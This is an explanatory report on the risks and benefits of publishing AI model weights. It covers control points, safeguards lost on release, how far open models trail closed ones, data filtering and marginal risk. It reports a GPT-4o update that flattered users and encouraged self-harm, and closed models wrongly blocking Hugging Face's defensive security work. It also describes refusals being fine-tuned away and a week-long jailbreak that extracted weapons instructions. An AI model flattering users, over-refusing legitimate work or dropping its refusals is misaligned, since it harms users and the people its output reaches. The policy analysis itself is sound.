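# Open access to powerful AI models: preventing misuse and checking concentrated power

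## What does it mean to decentralise access to a powerful AI model?

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish the model for anyone to download. Publishing decentralises access because many independent parties can then run or alter the model, and no single party can stop them all. Meta and Alibaba were already publishing large language models in 2023. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the debate reached a turning point in October of that year, when the White House used an executive order to ask for comment on the risks and benefits of publishing models.

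The dispute is about control points, the places where someone can refuse or withdraw access to a model, or observe how it is used. A company with a control point can cut off a customer who is planning an attack, but it can also cut off a reporter whose work annoys the company or a government that has power over it.

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, shows the difficulty. Suppose that a criminal, a dissident and a government each take a copy. The criminal wants to break into a hospital's network. K3 may refuse to help, but whoever holds the copy can train the refusals away without Moonshot ever knowing. Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round the refusals of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The dissident wants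 to translate leaked documents and check her phone for spyware. If she runs the model herself, no provider keeps a record of her questions or can close her account at the request of the police. The government wants to sort intercepted messages by political loyalty, and no company's terms of use prevent it from doing so.

The criminal, the dissident and the government all rely on nobody else controlling their copy of the model. If Moonshot had kept K3 to itself, the criminal and the dissident would both have lost something. The government would probably have lost the least, provided it was the one that regulates Moonshot.

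### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

Moonshot published K3's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical summary that accompanies the files, the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them to process each fragment of text. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and use in these ways. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives others access only through a service it controls, if at all.

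Open-weight and open-source mean different things, though journalists often use the terms interchangeably. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that open source traditionally includes the code and data an outsider would need to rebuild a system from scratch, and that many "open" AI releases leave these out. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* uses "open-source", for example, while Moonshot's own materials consistently say "open weight". The distinction matters less for controlling misuse than for transparency, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

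Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records, and a criminal might fine-tune one to stop refusing requests. CSET notes that fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training, so a published model is useful to people who could never have built it. The developer of a closed model decides who may fine-tune it and for what.

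Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, doesn't require access to the other model's weights. A competitor can put many questions to a closed model and train its own model on the answers, which can transfer some of the closed model's ability. The security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two closed American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Axios reported the claim without confirmation, and GLM's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to its request for comment. Developers of open-weight models also guard against distillation. For example, Databricks, an American data company, hosts Kimi models under terms that forbid customers to distil them into competing products.

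### Who has the weights, who has the computers, who does the training

Decentralising AI can mean spreading possession of the weights, control of the computers that run the model, or the training itself. K3 spread these very unevenly.

Possession of Kimi K3 was almost completely decentralised. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Once people in many countries have copies, no one can take them all back.

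Running the model is harder, because the hardware that Moonshot's summary lists as compatible is a data-centre server with NVIDIA B300 chips, well beyond what most individuals own. Most people who want K3 will rent it from a hosting company, which can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts much as Moonshot can. Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The dissident therefore still has to trust a company, but she can choose which one, and in which country. The government with its own data centre doesn't have to trust anyone, so for a model of this size, publishing the weights does the most for those who already have hardware.

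A small model may run on a laptop without a host, but it will generally do less than a larger one. Özcan and colleagues observed that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on the Hugging Face platform in July 2025, some were roughly 400 times larger than others.

K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models as a service, and whose revenue together with its affiliates' passes 20 million dollars over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that these contracts give the United States leverage, because if it put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts could no longer lawfully do business with the company. This would give the government real control over large, law-abiding hosts but do little about private copies. Licence terms are hard to enforce against people who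 ignore them, and Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

The release of K3 hardly decentralised training. Holders of K3 can fine-tune it, but very few could train its successor. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the same distinction between using a frontier model and being able to improve it as a leading laboratory would. Fully decentralised training would require many parties to pool their computers so that none of them owned the resulting model. K3 came from one company, and open access to the next model depends on some company deciding to publish again. Companies do change course. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only as a service, according to the model table kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

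### Between fully closed and fully public

CSET describes openness as a spectrum. Several positions lie between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one that anyone can copy, and they differ in who holds the control points.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse a use | Who can observe it | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed: only the developer's staff use the model | The developer | The developer | The developer |
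| Hosted service: customers send requests to the developer's computers | The developer, request by request | The developer, through its logs | The developer, by closing an account or retiring the model |
| Vetted access: only approved users | The developer, or a government that sets the conditions, before first use | The developer while it hosts the model; far less if users hold copies | The developer while it hosts the model; by contract only if users hold copies |
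| Delayed release: a hosted or vetted stage, then public weights | The developer until the release date | The developer until the release date | The developer until the release date, and nobody afterwards |
| Public weights | Each host, for its own customers; nobody on a private machine | Each host, for its own customers; nobody on a private machine | Nobody: a host can drop the model, but copies remain |

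A developer that hosts its model keeps all three powers. Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, detected use that could have supported biological weapons development, banned the accounts and reported them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to that closed system. But the same article reports that when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in on its own servers, closed models misclassified its defensive work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

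The table mostly names developers, but a state with authority over a developer can hold the same powers indirectly. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two closed Anthropic models, because of safety and national security concerns. Vetted access can therefore give a government a say in who receives the most capable systems. That may be desirable for a model that can find vulnerabilities in power-station software, but it is less so if the government has reason to fear some of the applicants.

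K3 had a short delayed release. Moonshot opened it as a hosted service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking ability jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 23 July, the two institutes published preliminary results and reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Moonshot could still have cancelled the release of the weights then, but it could not take them back once they were published.

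Özcan and colleagues would have developers decide model by model how far to open access, going only as far as evidence of the model's safety allows. They found no commonly adopted standard for judging that evidence, so much depends on who judges it. One company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Even without a deliberate delay, some time usually passes between the release of the first closed model with a given ability and the first open-weight model to match it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before everyone gets the same abilities without the same safeguards.

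Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models by four months in general ability. Its Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. They treated the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

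This is a generous test, since a model that lost nine times out of ten would still pass. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also says its figure may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot practise on, and because closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

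AISI measured only hacking skills, and put the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months. The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically minded novice to that of an expert with over ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 linked steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, did worse than even a closed model seven months older that had not been at the frontier, so the range of 4 to 7 months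 applies only to GLM-5.2, the best of the open-weight models.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the task results because it had fewer networks than tasks. The simulations also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they cannot show how the models would perform against a well-guarded company.

K3 was released too late to be included in either estimate. By Moonshot's own figures, it matches the best closed models on some programming tests. It scored 77.8 on ProgramBench, for example, compared with 76.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5. The joint government test found a much larger gap in hacking. K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser,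 K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation, but this is a guess that the institutes did not test.

Other estimates are longer. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. The gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), gives a range of 3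 to 12 months depending on the capability.

Four months is therefore near the short end of the range, and the private benchmarks give good reason to suspect that the true figure is higher for most purposes. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, after standing at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch's general figure rose slightly from its average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and the WeirdML team found that the gap had grown since January 2025. None of these studies shows how long defenders would have in another field, such as biology.

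### Two questions that people run together

Publishing a model's weights makes misuse harder to prevent in one respect, because it removes control points that the developer would otherwise have (see the table above). How much harm follows depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools, and on whether defenders gain as much from the model as attackers do.

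Whether that downside is acceptable depends partly on values and partly on how far anyone should trust the companies and governments that would otherwise hold the control points. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about this. The more than 70 companies that signed a July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models conceded that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban. Astral Codex Ten is more pessimistic about the risks, expecting criminals to use open-weight models for hacking and governments to ban the models after the first serious damage, but it also declines to campaign for a ban now. Its main reason is that a campaign before any such damage would fail and use up the goodwill of people worried about AI. A secondary reason is that open weights have benefits, such as letting a model truly belong to its user, which earn their supporters a chance to prove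 the pessimists wrong. Someone who agrees about how the models work, but thinks the first serious damage could be a pandemic, has reason not to wait.

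## Which safeguards are lost when model weights are public?

A criminal who wants a closed model's help in attacking a hospital has to get past several of the developer's safeguards. He needs an account to send any request, and the developer may require a payment card or, for the riskiest features, proof of identity. If he asks for a working attack on the software that holds the hospital's patient records, a filter, usually a smaller model, can block the request before it reaches the main model. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse because its developer trained it to decline such requests. If the model answers anyway, a second filter can withhold the answer.

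A patient criminal might break the job into small questions that each look like ordinary programming. The filters may let them all through, but the developer's staff or software can detect from its logs that the questions from one account add up to an attack. The developer can then close the account and report its owner to the police. If the criminal has found a new way around the refusals, the developer can fix the weakness for every customer at once. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model.

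Closed services differ in how many of these safeguards they have, and each safeguard can fail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that frontier developers rely on a combination of safeguards, none of which gives reliable assurance once the weights are public.

### The same request to a downloaded copy

If a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own hardware, no company oversees his use. If he rents access from a hosting company, the host can apply some of the safeguards that the developer of a closed model would.

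| Safeguard | Copy on the criminal's own machine | Copy at a hosting company |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Vanish | Survive if the host makes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Vanish, because he can leave them out | Survive if the host runs them |
| Trained refusal | Weakens: it stops only people who use the model as published | Weakens: some hosts may offer altered versions |
| Monitoring across conversations | Vanishes | Weakens: each host has only its own logs |
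| Account bans | Vanish | Weaken: he can move to another host |
| Reports to police | Vanish, unless someone notices the crime itself | Survive if the host detects the misuse |
| Updates | Reach him only if he installs them | Reach him if the host installs them |
| Withdrawal of the model | Vanishes | Weakens: one host can drop the model while others keep it |
| Gaps in what the model learnt | Survive until someone retrains the model | Survive until someone retrains the model |

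A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) argue that this helps honest users avoid accidents and deters unsophisticated criminals, but they concede that anyone with the weights can easily bypass the filters. Concordia AI is a safety organisation, and Z.AI develops the GLM models and publishes weights itself.

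A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so every copy includes them. But people who have the weights can remove the refusals, and a criminal may not need the skill to do this because others share altered versions. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk to safety researchers, Casper said that about 7,000 shared models had had their safeguards deliberately removed by their makers. The figure shows that such models are easy to obtain, but it doesn't measure the harm they have done. Honest users can also lose the refusals by accident. Concordia AI and Z.AI report that fine-tuning on even ordinary, harmless data can weaken them, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may have this problem.

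Few people own hardware that can run a model as large as K3, so Concordia AI and Z.AI expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But a criminal can avoid companies that host the model by renting bare servers and installing it himself. The company that owns the servers may then know only that someone is using its chips.

These differences complicate CAISI and AISI's July comparison of K3 with the leading American models. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the publicly sold versions have them on. The test therefore measured the models' capabilities rather than how much help a criminal could get from them, and by that second measure K3 may be less far behind than its scores suggest.

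### Why nobody can take a release back

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and its customers got the change without doing anything. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected model but could not have replaced the copies people already had.

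A correction to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it. A hospital probably will, but a criminal whose version does what he wants has good reason to keep it. Even willing users get the fix slowly, because many of them run models that someone else built on the original, and each of those builders has to adopt the correction too. Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that one flaw in a popular base model can therefore cause related failures in many products at once. They also point out that usage restrictions often disappear when people modify a model and upload it again.

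Investigators can recover a little of what the developer has lost. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether one model descends from another, and identifying marks that a developer can build into the weights. After an attack, these could help investigators trace where the criminal's model came from. They do not prevent the attack, and a determined user can defeat them with some effort.

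The developer also has to judge what people will be able to do with the model years later, because users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to other tools even though the weights stay the same. Casper and colleagues note that light fine-tuning and longer reasoning have raised some models well above their advertised abilities, and that researchers understand this hidden potential poorly in open-weight models. AISI, quoted in The Decoder, warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from the hacking skills of open models. How long the risk persists depends on the field. A model that finds flaws in 2026 software becomes less useful once everyone has patched that software. Biological risks may last longer because nobody can patch the human immune system in the same way.

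A developer can publish a model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, which is a reason to test the model first. Z.AI says it did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By its account, vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, a wider group then got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A useful evaluation has to include an attempt to strip the model's safeguards and retrain it, since some users will do the same. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

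### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learnt virology, removing its refusals will not give it that knowledge. Training-data filtering relies on this, and it has better evidence behind it than any other safeguard meant to survive release.

In the main experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (short fragments of text). One model learnt from all the data. For the others, they first removed documents on dual-use biology, which serves both medicine and weapons. They had a language model list telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on such topics, then flagged any training document that contained at least two. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training. A milder one used a second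 program to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They had trained the unfiltered model until it got half the questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on this test, but no worse on unrelated subjects.

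Finally, the researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (each one adjustment of the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training.

The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers may find it harder to gather enough of the right text, though the researchers say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

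An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, had some success against this. But none of the defences they tried stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents. A model with no background in biology might be bad at finding the right papers, as a layperson would be, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

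Two papers from October 2026 make the result look less secure. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) repeats the experiment with models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Filtering removed some of their ability to work with viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored almost all of it. This took more computing power for larger models, so filtering protects them better, but an attacker with enough computing power can still undo it.

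The other paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), disputes the usual explanation of *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering guarantees that a model has learnt nothing from the documents left out, but not that it will be slow to learn them later, because harmless documents may have taught it most of what it needs. In an experiment on the published *Deep Ignorance* models, rearranging some of the numbers inside one model, without retraining it or changing what it computed, reversed which of two models took longer to retrain. So at least part of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may reflect how the numbers are arranged rather than what the model doesn't know. The finding covers only those models and a limited amount of retraining. If it holds more widely, counting the retraining steps that a model withstands is a poor way to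 certify that it is safe to publish.

Results outside biology are mixed. Casper and colleagues' survey of the research found that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and badly on narrow topics and on general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse. They also report that a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, though developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to say why.

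Filtering also harms legitimate users in a way that scores on unrelated subjects don't measure. A vaccine laboratory that needs the model for the subject its developer removed isn't helped by good performance elsewhere. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) accepts that dual-use knowledge is hard to filter well, but considers filtering safer while safeguards added after training remain so weak. For closed models, it suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one. A developer of open-weight models could similarly publish the filtered version and host the complete one, but the laboratory would then need a company's permission again. Filtering also works on any subject, so a government could have information about a massacre removed as easily as information about a pathogen.

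### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried filtering out hacking data for a model about 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*: Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. It announced the model on 24 October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed data related to hacking from the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks in which a model is rewarded for success), but kept the general programming material.

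K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an article on the Belarusian technology site kv.by, adds that the test uses recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and other widely used software, and that the earlier K3 scored 33.3%.

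If the figures are right, the filter doubled the model's failure rate on these tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had scored 57 points higher than K3, and the filter removed fewer than 10 of those points. Moonshot published the filtered model as a safer release, yet it solves more than twice as many of these tasks as K3, which the company published in July.

One likely reason is that Moonshot started from an existing model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a great deal of further training, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking was presumably still there. The other is that hacking overlaps with programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. A model that gets much better at understanding and repairing large programs will probably get better at breaking them, even without being trained to. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap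 among the open questions about filtering, and judging by Moonshot's figures, filtering may not work well where the overlap exists.

Moonshot said that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than making a harmless model. By its own results, which ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces, it succeeded. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 91.0 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the internal test it scored below DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 85.7, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. But this standard allows an open-weight model to follow close behind the best closed ones indefinitely. The scores also apply only to the model as Moonshot published it, and do not show how much fine-tuning it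 would take to recover the lost points, a question O'Brien and colleagues set out to answer in biology.

### Training that resists tampering, and models with a part left out

Developers can also try to train a finished model to resist later fine-tuning. Some methods aim to protect the model's refusals, while others, known as unlearning, aim to remove knowledge it has acquired.

Methods for making models resist hostile fine-tuning have a poor record so far. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack these methods, even the best fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of removing it, which would explain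 why so little retraining brings it back.

Casper and colleagues suggested that these methods might work better during the main training than after it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried this with medical knowledge, filtering medical text out of the training data and then alternating ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. To make a billion-weight model trained this way match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Larger models lost less general ability for the same amount of protection.

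This is a much bigger gain than earlier methods achieved, but the model was tiny by current standards, and the people who designed the defence also carried out the attacks on it. Medical knowledge was only a stand-in for something more dangerous, and few people would want a published model that is this hard to teach medicine.

Modular training would avoid that trade-off. The developer trains the model so that a chosen kind of knowledge collects in a removable part, then publishes the model without that part. Approved biologists could use the complete model through a hosted service, while everyone else could download the published version. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

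Other proposals let the developer keep some control by publishing a copy that doesn't work on its own. The developer might keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, or encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues consider these possible stages on the way to a full release, not forms of open release, because users cannot run the whole model independently. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and current encryption methods can handle models with only tens of millions of weights, while K3 has 2.8 trillion.

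### What closed models fail to prevent

Safeguards on closed services fail too, so open models should be compared with closed services as they actually perform.

Users of closed models regularly find wordings that get past the refusals. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through a hosted service, and Concordia AI and Z.AI note that this can override its safeguards even though the customer never holds the weights. With a closed model, the developer may notice these workarounds and can then block them for everyone. But it often sees only part of what its customers are doing. When a request arrives through another company's app, the developer may know little about the person who typed it, and when a criminal spreads his questions over several services, each developer sees only some of them.

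Distillation can copy an ability from a closed model without anyone breaking in. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, Anthropic's control over Fable did not keep some of its ability out of a model that anyone can download.

Theft of a model's weights would be worse than an open release. A thief who copied the files could run the model with no account, filters or logs, just as if the developer had published it, and the developer could not get the copy back. But the public would have none of the benefits of an open release, and defenders might not know for some time that the thief had the model.

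Most safeguards on a closed model are meant to prevent misuse by the developer's customers, and they do little to prevent misuse by the developer itself. CAISI and AISI had good reason to test closed American models without their system-level safeguards, but the tests also show that such versions exist and that some people can use them. An employee or official with that access faces few of the checks that would stop a customer.

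## How much misuse have open-weight models added so far?

Nobody has measured how much misuse open-weight models have added, and the evidence varies with the kind of harm. The models have clearly added to the sexual images that people make of others without consent. They may have added to hacking, though most of the evidence comes from tests of what the models can do. In biology, the largest public laboratory trial found that even the best closed models of mid-2025 gave beginners little help.

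A criminal who writes a fraudulent email with Kimi K3 could perhaps have written it with an older model, or by himself. If so, K3 has added little to the harm even though he used it. Marginal risk counts only the difference:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

Expected harm weights each possible harm by its probability, so a small chance of a pandemic can outweigh a near certainty of some extra fraud. The expected harm without the release includes whatever harm people could do with other models, search engines and ordinary software. Subtracting this from the expected harm with the release gives the added harm, which can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

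Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built the framework that made it usual to discuss open models in terms of the harm they add. For each kind of misuse, they ask who would attack and how, how much of the harm happens already, and what defences exist. Then they ask what evidence shows that open models add to the harm, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. Those six did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

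A demonstration from September 2026 has the same gap. Mindgard, an AI security company, spent a week getting around the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 until it produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. CBS News describes the output at length but mentions no comparison with what the same person could have found with a search engine or another model, and no check that the instructions were right. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how much more dangerous the model would make a user.

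Some of the framework's first conclusions are now out of date. In February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. They rated the marginal risk of that use as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open-weight models can now carry out long attacks on simulated networks.

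OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models by fine-tuning them for harmful purposes and reported that they still did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, repeats the 2024 complaint that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with what people can already use.

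### When one developer holds back

In an invented example, a developer has a model that would cause 10 units of extra harm a month if anyone could download it. A unit might be a million pounds lost to ransomware. The model would be useful to criminals for the next 24 months, until defenders had fixed the weaknesses it exploits. A rival will publish an equally capable model in two months, whatever the first developer does.

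If the first developer publishes its model now, the total harm is 240 units. If it withholds the model, criminals wait two months for the rival's, and the total is 220. Withholding averts two months of added risk, or 20 units.

If every developer able to build such a model withholds it, they avert all 240 units. But each developer, considering only its own release, may conclude that it would add almost nothing. For example, if two developers publish equivalent models on the same day, withholding only one would prevent none of the harm, although the two releases together cause all of it. The marginal risk of one release therefore does not measure how much harm a rule binding every developer would prevent.

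The answer also depends on how certain the first developer is that its rival will publish. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rival publishes in two months and a 10% chance that nobody ever does. Withholding then averts 42 units on average (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 240), and more than half of that comes from the 10% case. A developer that defends a release on the grounds that somebody else would have done it anyway needs to be very sure of this. Its own decision may also change the odds, because a rival with nothing to match may be in less of a hurry.

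Real releases are less tidy than the example, because criminals take time to learn what a model can do, and someone may steal or distil a model that its developer withholds. Open-weight models take several months to catch up with the best closed ones, and this lag corresponds to the two months in the example. It limits what a closed developer can achieve alone, unless defenders use the time well.

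### Small additions and the choice of baseline

Regulators or developers who compare each new model only with those already public can approve a large increase in risk without noticing. If each release raises expected harm by 5% over the one before, and reviewers consider 5% acceptable each time, expected harm is 63% higher after ten releases. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this a "boiling frog" scenario, and the 2026 edition repeats the warning.

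*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects most strongly to developers justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one, a practice it calls "bad risk management policy". A company that has misjudged a closed model can quickly withdraw it and lower the baseline again, but the baseline stays raised after an open release because the weights can't be recalled.

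Using closed models as the baseline can also understate how much an open-weight model helps criminals. Concordia AI and Z.AI propose basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model beyond the frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it would get a simplified evaluation. This makes sense if criminals can use the best closed models freely, but someone whom Anthropic would detect and ban cannot rely on Claude. For that person, the relevant baseline is the best model already available without monitoring, and a new open-weight model may be a large improvement on that even if it is some way behind the frontier.

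The same framework partly addresses this by recommending that open-weight models be treated as dangerous at a lower threshold of ability than closed ones, since more people can alter them and nobody can supervise them all. It also makes the threshold depend on how well society could absorb the harm, so a model that is unacceptable one year could be acceptable the next if hospitals have repaired their software.

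### Hacking

The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and AISI shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its 41 Chrome flaws come from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that records how far a model gets towards a working attack on each flaw. The early stages include reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. In later stages, the model must read and change the program's memory at will and control the order in which the program runs instructions. At the last stage, the model can run any code it chooses.

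Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the last stage, so all its points came from earlier ones. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking, scored 24.4%.

K3 scored about 8 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on this test and, on average, got six steps further through the simulated network attack, "The Last Ones". It did no better than the American models, but the institutes tested those without their usual safeguards. For a criminal whom the safeguards would stop, GLM-5.2 is the relevant comparison.

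CAISI and AISI concluded from K3's one complete run of the network attack that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone has told it to and given it a way in. Four closed models on public sale had completed the attack in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven out of ten attempts. But anyone with enough hardware could use K3 for such attacks without a company monitoring them.

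The institutes called the results preliminary. K3's hosting limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench and is less certain than their estimates for other models. ExploitBench also gives the model the flaw, so it does not measure whether K3 could have found one.

Moonshot has since replaced K3, so the July assessment of that model doesn't show how far behind open-weight models are now. Moonshot reports that its newer K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 on ExploitBench, just below the average of the leading American models in July. If an independent test confirmed that score, Moonshot would have closed nearly all of the July gap in about three months, though the best closed models have since moved further ahead.

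None of these tests is evidence of an actual crime. Hackers' interest in using GLM-5.2, expressed on Russian-language forums, is some evidence of demand but not of damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that reports of criminals using AI in cyberattacks had become more frequent and more detailed over the previous year. It also found that more developers now regularly publish information on such threats, so some of the increase may come from better reporting.

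### Biology

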